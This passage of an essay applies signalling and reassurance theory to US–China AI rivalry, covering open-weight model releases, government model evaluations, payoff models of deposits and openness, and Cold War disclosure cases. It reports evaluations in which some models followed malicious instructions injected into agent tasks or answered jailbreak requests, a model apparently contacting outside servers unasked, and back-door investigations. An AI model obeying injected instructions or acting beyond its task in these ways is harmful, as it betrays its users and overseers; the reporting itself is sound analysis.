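A state that trails its rival in AI loses little by publishing its training methods, because the rival already knows better ones. This is true whether the state is benign or hostile, so the rival learns little about its intent. But a trailing state with hostile plans would still lose the element of surprise by revealing what it uses its systems for. The rival should therefore give more weight to a briefing on military uses than to a published method.

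### Why Chinese companies publish their models' weights

Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese developers have practised one form of openness on a large scale by publishing their models' weights for anyone to download. Some Chinese officials present this as a service to the world. Premier Li Qiang argued at the World Internet Conference of November 2026 that open source would help countries share the benefits of AI, according to Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5*. China Daily reported that the head of a Chinese developers' community said at the conference that China's approach reflected "the magnanimity of traditional Chinese culture". Colville traced part of the conference slogan to a 2017 State Council document that also called for technology to move both ways between civilians and the military.

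These are claims about generosity, and a hostile government could also be generous with software. The releases are weak as payment for several reasons.

The companies gain from publishing because it attracts users whom a little-known laboratory would otherwise struggle to reach. Z.ai, which floated on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a market value of about $65 billion by July, according to the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department unit that tests AI models.

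The state may also gain. The House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China concluded that Beijing uses open-weight models to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. They cited a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap exports with ties that users find hard to break. They also cited new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The committees are led by critics of China, and most of what they describe would also fit an ordinary company that gives a product away to win a market. But either motive would lead a hostile state to allow the releases.

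The releases also give the United States little that it lacks. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that on a set of narrow hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the strongest models of four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro about as well as one from five months earlier. Some of this capability may have come from American models. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that three US agencies had jointly accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from American systems to train their own, a practice called distillation. Tom's Hardware noted that several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on it.

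The release of Moonshot's Kimi-K3.1 Pro in November 2026 is the best argument that openness can signal benign intent, but a hostile government would not have given up much by allowing it. Moonshot said it was publishing the weights so that defenders everywhere, not just a few companies, could use the model to find and repair flaws. A government that planned to attack foreign networks would rather their defenders did not have such a tool. But attackers can use it too, and by Moonshot's account an American model, Mythos 5, scored three percentage points higher on a leading cybersecurity benchmark.

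If 95 per cent of benign governments in China's position and 90 per cent of hostile ones would allow their companies to publish, an observer who sees Chinese companies publishing should raise the probability that China's government is benign from, say, 0.3 to 0.31.

### What published weights prove

Weights are much stronger evidence, because they are the system itself. DeepSeek's own test results suggested that its V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) ran the model on rented chips, using tests that DeepSeek had not chosen and some that were not public, and found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

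A company that lets outsiders use a model only through its own servers can change the model they are testing. CAISI avoided this problem with GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers, and warned that tests through the developers' services might give different results. It couldn't do the same with Kimi K3, which it tested with UK AISI in July 2026, before Moonshot had published the weights. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the two institutes to a selection of tests. Their overall estimate of its hacking ability relied on a single set of 41 tasks and was less certain than for other models. TechInformed later reported that Moonshot had released the weights under its own licence.

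Published weights also let outsiders investigate a suspicion. In 2026 Cohere Labs found that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, tried to send a line of text to an Alibaba server in Beijing in fewer than one task in 100,000 while running offline. It also tried, without being asked, to fetch files from an Alibaba server in Singapore. Colville recounted that other security companies reproduced the behaviour and looked for signs of a deliberate back door. One company, Zenity Labs, found no trigger for the behaviour, which a planted back door would be expected to have. None of the companies could rule out a back door, but each thought an accident in training more likely.

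Investigators could learn only about the model. The Qwen tests could make a planted back door seem less likely, but they could not show what Beijing intends to do with AI, because weights do not contain government plans. The weights also do not show whether China's armed forces use the same model or what its developers have kept back. A published model may be unrepresentative of a country's AI even if nobody meant to deceive.

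### How US agencies read the releases

American agencies have treated the published weights mainly as evidence of strength and danger. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with American ones. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions inserted into their tasks. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, that model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the exercise a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". The officials evidently held their view of China before the tests, and the results gave them no reason to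 change it.

Two months later CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and took its release as a sign of growing depth in China's AI industry, which is a conclusion about capability. By July 2026 GLM-5.2 had fixed one earlier weakness, and none of the publicly known attacks could hijack it. CAISI recorded the improvement, but also a new concern, that the model never refused requests to build working attacks on software. The British and American testers found that Kimi K3 never refused such requests either, and that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network. As the models improved, they gave the United States more to worry about, and their openness made those worries easier to document.

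The Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems in an order dated 24 July, which became public on 19 October. According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), the department argued that Chinese law gives the government extensive access to private companies' infrastructure, and that text typed into DeepSeek's applications could reach China. An agency could largely avoid that danger by running the published weights on its own machines instead of using DeepSeek's servers. But the order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. The department said the models themselves "may contain malware", according to The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*. Anyone can search the weights for hidden behaviour, but the Qwen investigation showed how hard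 it is to prove that there is none.

Congressional committees went further in November. They wanted a ban on Chinese models throughout federal systems and contracts, Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reported. The House Select Committee on China announced the committees' findings in a press release, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The committees also described break-ins at several South Korean banks, in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Cursor, an American coding company that had built its own model on one of Moonshot's, told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk".

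The agencies mostly interpreted their evidence fairly. They asked what the models could do and whether they were safe to use, and they could answer both questions from the weights. But even an agency that tried to judge Beijing's intentions would have learned little from the models' release, because a hostile government would have had almost as much reason to publish them as a benign one.

Openness could help tell a benign China from a hostile one if publishing models became a real sacrifice. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought Beijing might soon tighten its rules because models such as GLM-5.2 were rapidly closing the gap with the frontier. The House committees mentioned reports that Beijing had considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. If Beijing closes them just as they become worth keeping secret,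 Washington will have reason to conclude that China had given up little by being open earlier. If Chinese companies overtook the American ones and Beijing still let them publish, it would be giving away an advantage that a hostile government would want to keep.

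## Whether openness today vouches for a state that later gains a decisive advantage

A rival that carefully studies what a government reveals about its AI may correctly conclude that the government is not planning an attack. But the rival has only seen how the government behaves while other states can still hurt it. If AI later gives the government a decisive advantage, it will no longer have to fear retaliation. A hostile government that expects to gain such an advantage benefits more from being trusted now than a benign one does, because it needs its rivals to wait until it is too strong to stop.

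### Why a rising state's restraint is hard to believe

Yoder compares reassurance with coercive bargaining, in which a state tries to convince a rival that it would fight for something. As a state grows stronger, its threats become easier to believe, but its reassurances become harder to believe. A state that would fight for an island today will be more willing to do so when it has a bigger navy. But a state that leaves the island alone today may do so only because it is weak. If it is hostile, it also has a reason to look harmless, since seizing the island early could provoke others into blocking its rise.

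Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s, which had done little to overturn the American-led order. Some American observers pointed out that a hostile China would have behaved the same way, because cooperation let it avoid containment and keep growing. Their doubts led the United States to hedge by competing with China, but not to start a preventive war.

Kydd's two-round game leaves out this problem because neither state outgrows the other between rounds. Kydd concluded in 2005 that when reassurance fails, the natural explanation is that at least one side is hostile. If Yoder is right, that conclusion is unreliable, because a benign rising state can behave well and still not be believed.

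Yoder describes another barrier, which is that most reassuring acts also leave a benign state vulnerable, and not only to the rival it wants to reassure. American openness toward China could help Russia if Beijing passed on what it learned. Benign states therefore tend to make small gestures, which hostile states can easily copy. Threats are different because a leader who stakes his reputation on a threat loses nothing if he means to carry it out.

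The other barrier is that a rival often cannot tell which goal an act serves. Yoder notes that China might want control of the South China Sea for its natural resources, for military power, to control shipping, or because of its national identity. The United States would worry much more about the military and shipping motives than the others, so a hostile China would claim a harmless one. The same ambiguity would affect AI. A government that refuses to show a data centre can say it is protecting a company's trade secrets, and one that opens its medical models reveals little about its military ones.

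Yoder does not rule out reassurance. He cites formal models in which a rising state's signals still carry enough information to prevent all-out preventive war between benign states, though often not enough to prevent costly competition.

### What each state would pay to avoid an attack

A large future gain can spoil a signal, as in this example with invented payoffs. Suppose a state will gain a decisive advantage unless its rival attacks first. Peace is worth 10 to the state whether it is benign or hostile. Only a hostile state wants to dominate, and it values domination at 50. A preventive attack is worth −5 to either type.

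A benign state gets 10 if it is left alone and −5 if it is attacked, so it would give up as much as 15 to avoid the attack. A hostile state would give up as much as 55, because if it is left alone it will go on to dominate. Suppose the rival will hold back only if the state makes a large sacrifice, such as scrapping some of its data centres. Both types would make a sacrifice of 12, but only the hostile state would make one of 20. No sunk cost can therefore single out the benign state, and a sacrifice greater than 15 would suggest that the state is hostile.

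Patell and Guest prove a general version of this result. In their models, a government knows whether it is restrained or aggressive and chooses how costly a signal to send. Its rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the government gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it to threaten the rival's survival, which they call "trampling". With sunk costs, they find no outcome in which the restrained government sends the signal and the aggressive one does not. Any cost high enough to make the aggressive government accept war rather than send the signal would make the restrained government accept war too.

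Instalment costs fail for the same reason. A government that pays every year to host foreign inspectors pays whether or not it later mistreats other states, so the expense does not change what it will want to do once dominant. Patell and Guest allow that such spending might help indirectly, because voters may be angrier about a broken promise if the country has already spent money on it.

The underlying difficulty has been called the *power-shift problem*. A signal sent today has to be evidence of how a government will behave once it is far less constrained, and a penalty has to hurt a country that may by then be far richer. If AI produces very rapid growth, a sum that looks enormous today could be trivial by the time the government is tempted to break its word.

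### Deposits that a state would forfeit

A penalty that falls only on a state that attacks works better. Suppose the state deposits assets with a neutral country and loses them if it uses its advantage against the rival. A hostile state then gets 50 minus the value of the deposit if it attacks, and 10 if it keeps the peace. If the deposit is worth more than 40, the hostile state does better by keeping the peace. A benign state loses nothing, since it never meant to attack.

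Both types of government will make such a deposit, so the rival does not learn which type it faces, but it has less need to know. Patell and Guest find that, for both tied hands and reducible costs, the penalty must be at least as large as the hostile government's gain from trampling.

They also find that a penalty reveals a state's type in one special case, when the aggressive government is so worried about losing its lead later that it would rather fight now than hold a decisive advantage and not use it. With the numbers above, it would have to value such a peace at −5 or less instead of 10, and the penalty would have to be at least 55 for only the benign state to accept it.

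A public promise is the simplest way to arrange a penalty, but it is a poor substitute for a deposit because other governments usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate in future, and a dominant state may not need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because a country that could out-innovate its rivals might prefer that to ruling them as a tyrant. They doubt this penalty would be enough on its own.

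Patell and Guest point out that if the holder of a deposit returns it on a fixed date, a hostile state can wait until then and attack the next day. They suggest depositing something that the owner can use without ever taking it back, such as AI chips. The United States could house a large number of chips in a country over which it has little control and run them remotely. If it attacked, the host could seize or destroy them. Alternatively, the holder could return the deposit some years after AI reaches an agreed level, which would give rivals time to catch up or negotiate.

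The size of the deposit is also hard to set, since growth could make it trivial. Patell and Guest suggest a deposit that grows with the American economy, or one made up of objects that AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

A dominant state might also take its chips back by force. The host could destroy them as soon as it saw an attack begin, so the attacker would have to strike the host and the rival at the same moment. But if the host destroyed them in time only half the time, the deposit in the example would have to exceed 80 to have the same effect.

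The larger the deposit, the more a benign state could lose to a dishonest or mistaken host. Suppose a benign state faces a one in five chance of attack without the deposit, and avoiding that risk is worth 3 to it. It will refuse to make a deposit of 80 if it thinks the chance of wrongful seizure is 4 per cent or more.

Patell and Guest do not expect the United States to accept such an arrangement under present conditions, and they think it far from obvious that it should. They propose it for a future in which the danger of preventive war looks much greater.

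### When opening costs a state its lead

Transparency can signal benign intent where a sunk cost cannot, because a state that shows a rival how its AI systems work may lose its lead. A benign state can accept that loss if its rival is peaceful, but a hostile state would lose its chance to dominate.

Suppose a closed state has a one in five chance of being attacked. If it opens its AI systems, it gives up 2 units of payoff, is no longer at risk of attack, and loses its lead with probability *q*. The other numbers are the same as before.

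A benign state that stays closed gets 10 four times in five and −5 otherwise, an average of 7. It values peace equally with or without a lead, so it gets 10 − 2 = 8 if it opens, and it therefore chooses to open.

A hostile state that stays closed gets an average payoff of 39. If it opens, it gets 50 if it keeps its lead and dominates, or 10 if it loses its lead, minus 2 for opening in either case. If *q* is the probability that it loses its lead, its average payoff from opening is 48 − 40*q*, which is less than 39 when *q* is above 0.225. The hostile state will then refuse to open, and the rival can tell it apart from a benign state.

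The result changes with the danger of staying closed.

| Chance that a closed state suffers attack | Benign state | Hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Stays closed | Refuses if *q* is above 0.09 |
| 0.2 | Opens | Refuses if *q* is above 0.23 |
| 0.4 | Opens | Refuses if *q* is above 0.50 |
| 0.6 | Opens | Refuses if *q* is above 0.78 |
| 0.8 | Opens | Always opens |
| 1 | Opens | Always opens |

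If a state that stays closed is certain to be attacked, both types open even if they are sure to lose their lead, so the rival learns nothing from their openness. Openness is most informative when it erodes the state's lead and the rival does not punish staying closed too severely. At the top of the table, where staying closed is almost safe, a benign state has no reason to open. If *q* is also small, only the hostile state opens.

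The weakest part of this case is how the rival reacts to a state staying closed. If only hostile states stay closed and the rival knows this, it has good reason to attack every closed state. The chance of attack would then rise, hostile states would start to open, and openness would stop being informative. The arrangement can last only if the rival has some reason not to attack even a state it believes to be hostile. With the earlier figures, a loss of 100 under domination and 30 in a war, the rival would not choose war if it saw less than a three in ten chance that the state would ever gain a decisive advantage. The remaining danger of attack would come from a crisis or a miscalculation.

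Yoder mentions a policy that would have a similar effect, in which a state facing a rising rival applies limited containment regardless of how the rival behaves. A hostile rival then gains less by pretending to be friendly. American chip rules work a little like this, since they restrict China however many models its companies publish. Such containment makes voluntary openness more believable but also less rewarding, so a benign state may not bother. Yoder also suggests that a declining state could withdraw from a region and watch what the rising state does there. But letting a rival gain a decisive advantage in AI to see how it behaves would be reckless, since the declining state might be unable to correct the mistake.

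The example also assumes that losing the lead does not harm a benign state, which is true only if the rival is benign too. Suppose a rival that catches up might go on to dominate, leaving either type 50 worse off than peace would. If the chance of that is 5 per cent, the benign state opens if *q* is at most 0.40, and the hostile state refuses if *q* is above 0.21. At 10 per cent both limits are 0.20, and above 10 per cent no opening separates the types. An opening that risks the lead can therefore work as a signal only between states that already think each other fairly safe.

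Transparency that reveals nothing useful to a rival, such as a tour of a data centre, hardly puts a state's lead in AI at risk, so it gives the rival little reason to believe that the state has renounced domination.

### Leaders who change

Even a sincere government may not stay benign, since its leaders may be replaced or may want more once they can have it. Patell and Guest call this the *type-shift problem*. The risk is especially hard to judge when the state might gain a decisive advantage, because no official has ever held one. A rival may therefore assume that anyone who did would abuse it.

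In one model, a rival has seen a convincing signal but thinks that the restrained government will turn aggressive with probability *p* before it gains its advantage. If the rival would lose *V* by being dominated and *c* by fighting a preventive war, waiting has an expected loss of *pV*. The rival holds back only if *p* is no greater than *c*/*V*. If *V* is 100 and *c* is 30, it will tolerate at most a 30 per cent chance that the government turns aggressive.

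Patell and Guest present this calculation as a threat to the outcome in which a large penalty restrains both types. It applies better to signals that only reveal what a government wants now, because a penalty that exceeds the gain from domination would also deter a benign government that later turned hostile. It would fail if the new leaders valued domination more than the penalty's designers expected. In the earlier example, a deposit of 45 stops a state that values domination at 50, but not one that values it at 60.

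Institutions that outlast a government can reduce the danger. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, and having Congress require presidents to consult it before using force against a foreign state. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is likely to last, more than a week. A first strike by AI systems might fall outside a definition like that, because it might involve no soldiers and be over much sooner.

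Patell and Guest also propose more openness inside the American government. The secretary of defense can currently exempt some of the most secret weapons programmes from normal reporting, so only a few committee leaders and their staff learn of them. Ending that exemption for weapons developed with AI would make it harder for a later administration to prepare a first strike without anyone in Congress objecting. But they warn that rivals could take a new rule about AI weapons as a sign that such weapons are close, and speed up their own programmes.

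Regular talks between governments would also help, because they give a rival new evidence about whoever is in power, while a single declaration becomes less informative as leaders change. A government can still profess good intent in these talks without meaning it, but a marked shift in tone might warn the rival that something has changed.

### Whether great powers can know each other's intentions

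Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, rejects the idea that better signals will solve these problems. He argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions, so competition will remain normal among great powers. He also distinguishes a state's present plans from the ones it will have after reconsidering them. Openness can at best reveal present plans, but a rival that fears a decisive advantage most needs to know the later ones.

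The International Security policy brief *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* applies the argument to the two countries and warns that such uncertainty can set off a spiral of arming. In a later book, Rosato argues that the Soviet Union and the United States still mistrusted each other and competed for advantage even at the end of the Cold War.

One chapter of that book, *Against Optimism*, disputes the view that many weak clues can add up to a dependable one. This matters for Patell and Guest, who hope that a government can reassure its rivals by combining several measures that are each inadequate. A single deception, such as a secret programme, could defeat several of those measures at once.

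Charles Glaser, Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen replied to Rosato in *Correspondence* (2015), published in *International Security*. Glaser and Kydd had argued earlier that a state that wants only security can usually show it, for instance by cutting its forces or by choosing defensive weapons when offensive ones would be more efficient. Yoder takes a position between the two sides, accepting that reassurance is often harder than Kydd and Glaser supposed but denying that it is hopeless.

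Rosato and his critics disagree about whether a state can be confident of a rival's intentions, but a state can often decide against war without that confidence. If it would lose 100 from domination and 30 from war, it would hold back even if it saw a 30 per cent chance that its rival would one day use a decisive advantage against it. Rosato's doubts matter more as the feared loss grows. If domination meant a loss of 1,000, the state could tolerate only a 3 per cent chance, and it is hard to imagine any amount of openness that would justify so much trust in a government's future leaders.

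### How much reassurance a rival needs

So far the rival has mostly been certain that a decisive advantage is coming, but real rivals would be much less sure, as Patell and Guest point out. If the rival sees an even chance that a decisive advantage is possible, and an even chance that the United States would then gain it, the chance of facing one is only one in four. With the same losses of 100 and 30, the rival would lose 25 on average by waiting, even if it were sure that the United States was hostile, so it would hold back without any reassurance.

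If the rival became 60 per cent sure of each point, the danger would rise to 36 per cent, and the rival would attack a state it knew to be hostile. It would still wait if it thought the chance of hostility was below 83 per cent, so a modest signal could be enough to prevent a war.

Openness that reveals a wide lead can remove these doubts and alarm the rival more than it reassures it. Katzke and Futerman think an alarmed rival might choose a limited strike, perhaps a cyberattack or a conventional attack on data centres, hoping the war would stay small. A rival that expects losses of 10 instead of 30 from a war will tolerate much less risk that the other state's intentions are bad.

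Patell and Guest also point out that reassurance need not last for ever. A rival that expects to catch up in AI, or to find another source of strength, needs the leader's restraint only until then. Suppose it thinks that a benign government has a 5 per cent chance of turning hostile in any year and would then stay hostile. The chance that the government has turned hostile is 26 per cent after six years and 30.2 per cent after seven, so a rival that tolerates a 30 per cent risk would accept a wait of six years. At 10 per cent a year, it would accept only three.

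This reply is less useful if the leader's advantage grows over time. Patell and Guest's definition of a decisive advantage includes the ability to keep it indefinitely, so a rival that believed in such an advantage would not expect to catch up. Temporary reassurance suits a rival that expects a few dangerous years in which the leader is ahead but can still be caught.

### Limits built into AI systems and weapons

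A government could also try to make its AI refuse to help with an attack, whoever was in power. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, in line with promises the United States has already made in the United Nations Charter and the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué, a joint statement with China.

Publishing such a text is easy, so its value as a signal would depend on how hard it was to remove. Patell and Guest suggest a public procedure for changing the specification, audits whenever someone removes the rule, and strict limits on who can use a model without it. A government that wanted to attack would then have to involve more people and might have to change the rule in public. This burden would be very small compared with the gain from domination.

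A stronger measure would make an attack impossible. Patell and Guest call this a *foreclosure guarantee*. One version would prevent an AI system from acquiring dangerous abilities, such as designing radically new weapons. Another would leave the abilities in place but make the system refuse to use them against another state, even if its own government ordered it to. If a rival were sure that either guarantee would hold, it would not have to judge the government's intentions.

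Patell and Guest admit that nobody can yet provide such a guarantee. Users often get AI systems to do things the developers meant them to refuse. Dangerous abilities may also appear as a by-product of general improvement, so developers would have to find and suppress them. Limits built into the chips might eventually help but could take several years to develop. Even a system that never worked on weapons might make scientific discoveries that others turned into weapons, and forbidding all such research would sacrifice much of AI's benefit.

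A restrained system might also refuse to attack but help build a successor that would not refuse. Developers could try to make each system insist that its successors keep the same limits. That would be technically very difficult, and a mistake would be dangerous because they might be unable to correct it. Somebody could also use the same method to lock in malicious principles.

Other proposals would limit the weapons themselves. An *active shield* is a weapon that works only in defence. Nuclear weapons already have locks that prevent an unauthorised officer from firing them, but these do not restrain the state that holds the codes. A simple shield might be a missile that disables itself when it enters the rival's airspace, which requires only that it track its own location. A weapon that fires only after an enemy attack has to detect who attacked first, but its owner might fake an attack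 to unlock it, and an enemy might hide a real one to keep it locked. Shields would also have to make up a large part of the arsenal, or the owner could attack with its other weapons.

If sensors detected a first strike, an automatic mechanism might punish the attacker by cutting power to its military data centres. Patell and Guest see a partial precedent in the 2015 United Nations resolution on Iran's nuclear programme, under which sanctions would return after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A mechanism that nobody could stop might punish a state that had attacked no one. An override could prevent this, but the mechanism might then fail against a dominant state that could seize control of it.

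These limits would change the purpose of openness. A rival's experts would come to check whether the limits work, and limits that work restrain hostile leaders as well as benign ones. The evidence would therefore stay useful after a change of government, provided the experts could return to check that nobody had removed the limits or built a system without them elsewhere.

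## How rivals have read openness and restraint in the past

Governments disclosed military secrets to rivals, or gave up weapons, long before AI. Archives, defectors and inspectors have since revealed much of what those governments were doing, so researchers can compare it with what their rivals believed. Interpreting each case requires knowing what the government showed or gave up, what a hostile government would have lost by doing the same, and what the rival concluded and when.

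### Open Skies, 1955

At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange complete plans of their military establishments and let each other photograph their territory from the air. Neither side would then be able to mass forces for a surprise attack unnoticed.

A hostile United States would have lost little by agreeing to mutual aerial inspection. Soviet officials could already buy maps of America and read about its bases in newspapers, while Moscow kept foreigners out of much of its territory. An American government that planned to strike first would have given up some chance of surprise but gained photographs of the airfields it needed to bomb.

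In July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, answered politely, but Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, told Eisenhower the same day that the plan was a way of spying on the Soviet Union. He had some reason to think so. Eisenhower had approved the development of the U-2 spy plane the year before, and from July 1956 American pilots flew it over Soviet territory without permission.

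Khrushchev's refusal was weak evidence that the Soviet Union was hostile, because a benign leader with a weakness to hide might also have refused. Many American officials feared that the Soviet Union was building far more long-range bombers than the United States, but U-2 photographs later helped to show that it was not. British ministers also had a weakness to hide between the wars, when they opposed inspections of their depleted stocks.

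NATO members and former members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed the Open Skies treaty in 1992. It limited how much detail cameras on observation flights could record and let every member obtain copies of the pictures. Since the Cold War was already over, the treaty is better evidence that trust makes openness possible than that openness creates trust. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.

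### The radar and the chemical weapons, 1987

In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. A 1972 treaty limiting missile defences allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, and this one was deep inland. The Reagan administration called it a violation. In September 1987 Moscow let three American congressmen, all Democrats, walk through the unfinished buildings with their advisers and take photographs.

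A hostile Soviet government would have lost little by allowing the visit, since the United States already knew where the radar was and which way it faced. Moscow had also picked visitors who were critical of Reagan's arms policy. The Pentagon feared that the radar could direct a missile defence. The visitors came home doubting this, but the administration still called the radar a violation. Two years later, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar was a violation, and Moscow agreed to dismantle it. The admission was the stronger signal, because a government that meant to go on cheating would have had more to lose by confessing than by giving a tour.

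In April 1987, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union had stopped producing chemical weapons. That October, it invited diplomats and experts from some 45 countries to its chemical weapons site at Shikhany and showed them 19 kinds of munition. The munitions were real, but Soviet chemists were secretly developing a new family of nerve agents, now known as Novichok. The chemist Vil Mirzayanov made the program public in the early 1990s, confirming some Western officials' suspicion that Moscow had shown only its older weapons.

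The Shikhany visit misrepresented a still partly secret programme as open, although most of what the visitors saw was accurate. This does not mean Gorbachev planned to attack anyone. His government was reassuring the West while some of its institutes continued their work as before, and a foreign observer could not easily have told how much of this he intended.

### What Gorbachev gave up

Gorbachev's other concessions involved weapons, territory and political power. According to the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, Moscow dropped its demand in February 1987 that intermediate-range missiles be settled together with strategic weapons and missile defence. It then agreed to scrap its new Oka missile, although Soviet negotiators maintained that the missile's range was too short for the planned treaty to cover. Under the treaty, which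 Reagan and Gorbachev signed that December, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

In February 1988 Gorbachev confirmed publicly that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan. On 7 December he told the United Nations that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 men and 10,000 tanks within two years. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary.

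Kydd's model gives a way to rank Gorbachev's moves by asking which ones a hostile Soviet Union would have refused to make. It might well have accepted the missile treaty, because the treaty left it with thousands of other nuclear weapons and, American intelligence agencies thought, the ability to wage a nuclear war. It might also have left Afghanistan, since its army was not winning there.

The Soviet army would have needed its tank divisions in East Germany to invade Western Europe at short notice, so a government planning an invasion would not have sent them home. By this reasoning, the withdrawal Gorbachev announced in December 1988 should have been the turning point once it began, but Reagan had already changed his mind before the announcement.

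### Who believed Gorbachev, and when

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, traces American views of Soviet intentions. It draws on interviews with former officials and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, covering this and two other cases. Reagan, his secretary of state, George Shultz, and his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, all started out suspicious of Moscow. They and the intelligence agencies then saw the same Soviet concessions but drew different conclusions.

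| Observer | Evidence it relied on most | When its view changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reagan and Shultz | Soviet behaviour and their own meetings with Soviet leaders | Gradually from 1987, decisively in spring 1988 |
| Weinberger | Probably Gorbachev's commitment to communism | Never |
| Intelligence agencies, in their joint estimates | Soviet military strength | Mid-1989 |

Reagan and Shultz began to reconsider their view of Soviet intentions in 1987, partly because Gorbachev accepted the American proposal on missiles. Two developments in the spring of 1988 convinced them that those intentions had changed. The Soviet Union began withdrawing from Afghanistan, which Shultz took as a sign that Moscow no longer claimed a right to hold on to every communist state, and Gorbachev proposed competitive elections, secret ballots and independent courts. When a reporter asked Reagan that summer whether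 the Cold War was over, he said he thought so.

Gestures that required almost no sacrifice from the Soviet Union also persuaded Reagan. He gave Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to emigrate, and took it as a good sign when some of them received exit permits. Over four summits, he came to think of Gorbachev as a friend. Reagan's trust may have been well placed, but a hostile Soviet leader could have let a few people leave and been friendly in person.

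Weinberger saw the missile treaty as a complete Soviet surrender to American demands, but wrote in 1990 that neither the treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that Moscow had given up its aggressive plans. In 2002 he was still pointing out that Gorbachev was a committed communist. Yarhi-Milo offers several possible explanations, including that Weinberger ignored whatever contradicted his beliefs, or that he remained suspicious because he had spent much less time with Soviet leaders than Reagan and Shultz had. His private papers were still classified when she wrote, so she had to rely on his memoirs and interviews.

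The intelligence agencies thought Gorbachev wanted a pause in the competition so that he could repair the Soviet economy and rebuild Soviet power, and in the meantime weaken Western support for modernising NATO's weapons. They could therefore explain every concession as a sign of how much he needed the pause. Because they also overestimated Soviet forces and spending, they overstated Soviet hostility. They did not begin to see the Soviet military as weaker until late 1989, when the cuts were under way. Even five days after the Berlin Wall fell, they warned in an estimate that the Warsaw Pact might attack Western Europe without provocation.

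The agencies had some reason to be suspicious. Yoder warns that rising states may behave well only until they are strong, and the same could be true of a declining state that expects to recover. But under the agencies' theory, Gorbachev could do almost nothing to reassure them except shrink his army, and that would work only once they had counted the cuts.

The documents that Yarhi-Milo read show that Reagan's view of the Soviet Union softened while American defence officials were telling him that they thought Soviet military power was still growing. Realist scholars have explained the end of the Cold War by the decline of Soviet power, but these documents make it unlikely that Reagan relaxed because he believed the Soviet Union had become weaker.

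### South Africa's bombs

On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told the South African parliament that the country had secretly built six nuclear bombs, begun a seventh, and dismantled them all. He had ordered the dismantling soon after taking office in 1989. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, but did not tell them about the bombs. Suspicion grew over the next two years, partly because the country had declared so much highly enriched uranium. When de Klerk disclosed the programme, he also gave the inspectors access to its sites and staff.

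A hostile government would have lost its bombs, one of the largest sacrifices a state can make. It would also have lost the chance to rebuild them in secret, because inspectors now knew which buildings and people to watch.

South African officials had destroyed most of the design documents before the announcement, so the inspectors could not reconstruct the programme's history from them. But the uranium and the enrichment plant's operating records still existed. The inspectors worked out how much bomb-grade uranium the plant could have produced and compared it with what they could measure. In September 1993 the IAEA reported that the amounts were consistent and that it had found no sign of surviving weapons.

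South Africa was unusually likely to be believed when it disclosed that it had dismantled its nuclear bombs. Its war on the Angolan border had ended, white minority rule was ending, and the government wanted to escape its isolation. No stronger state was looking for a reason to attack it. Some critics thought that de Klerk mainly wanted to keep the bombs out of the hands of the next government, a motive from which foreign rivals could learn little about his intentions towards them. But most foreign governments only needed to know that the bombs were gone, and the disclosure showed this.

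### Iraq's missing weapons

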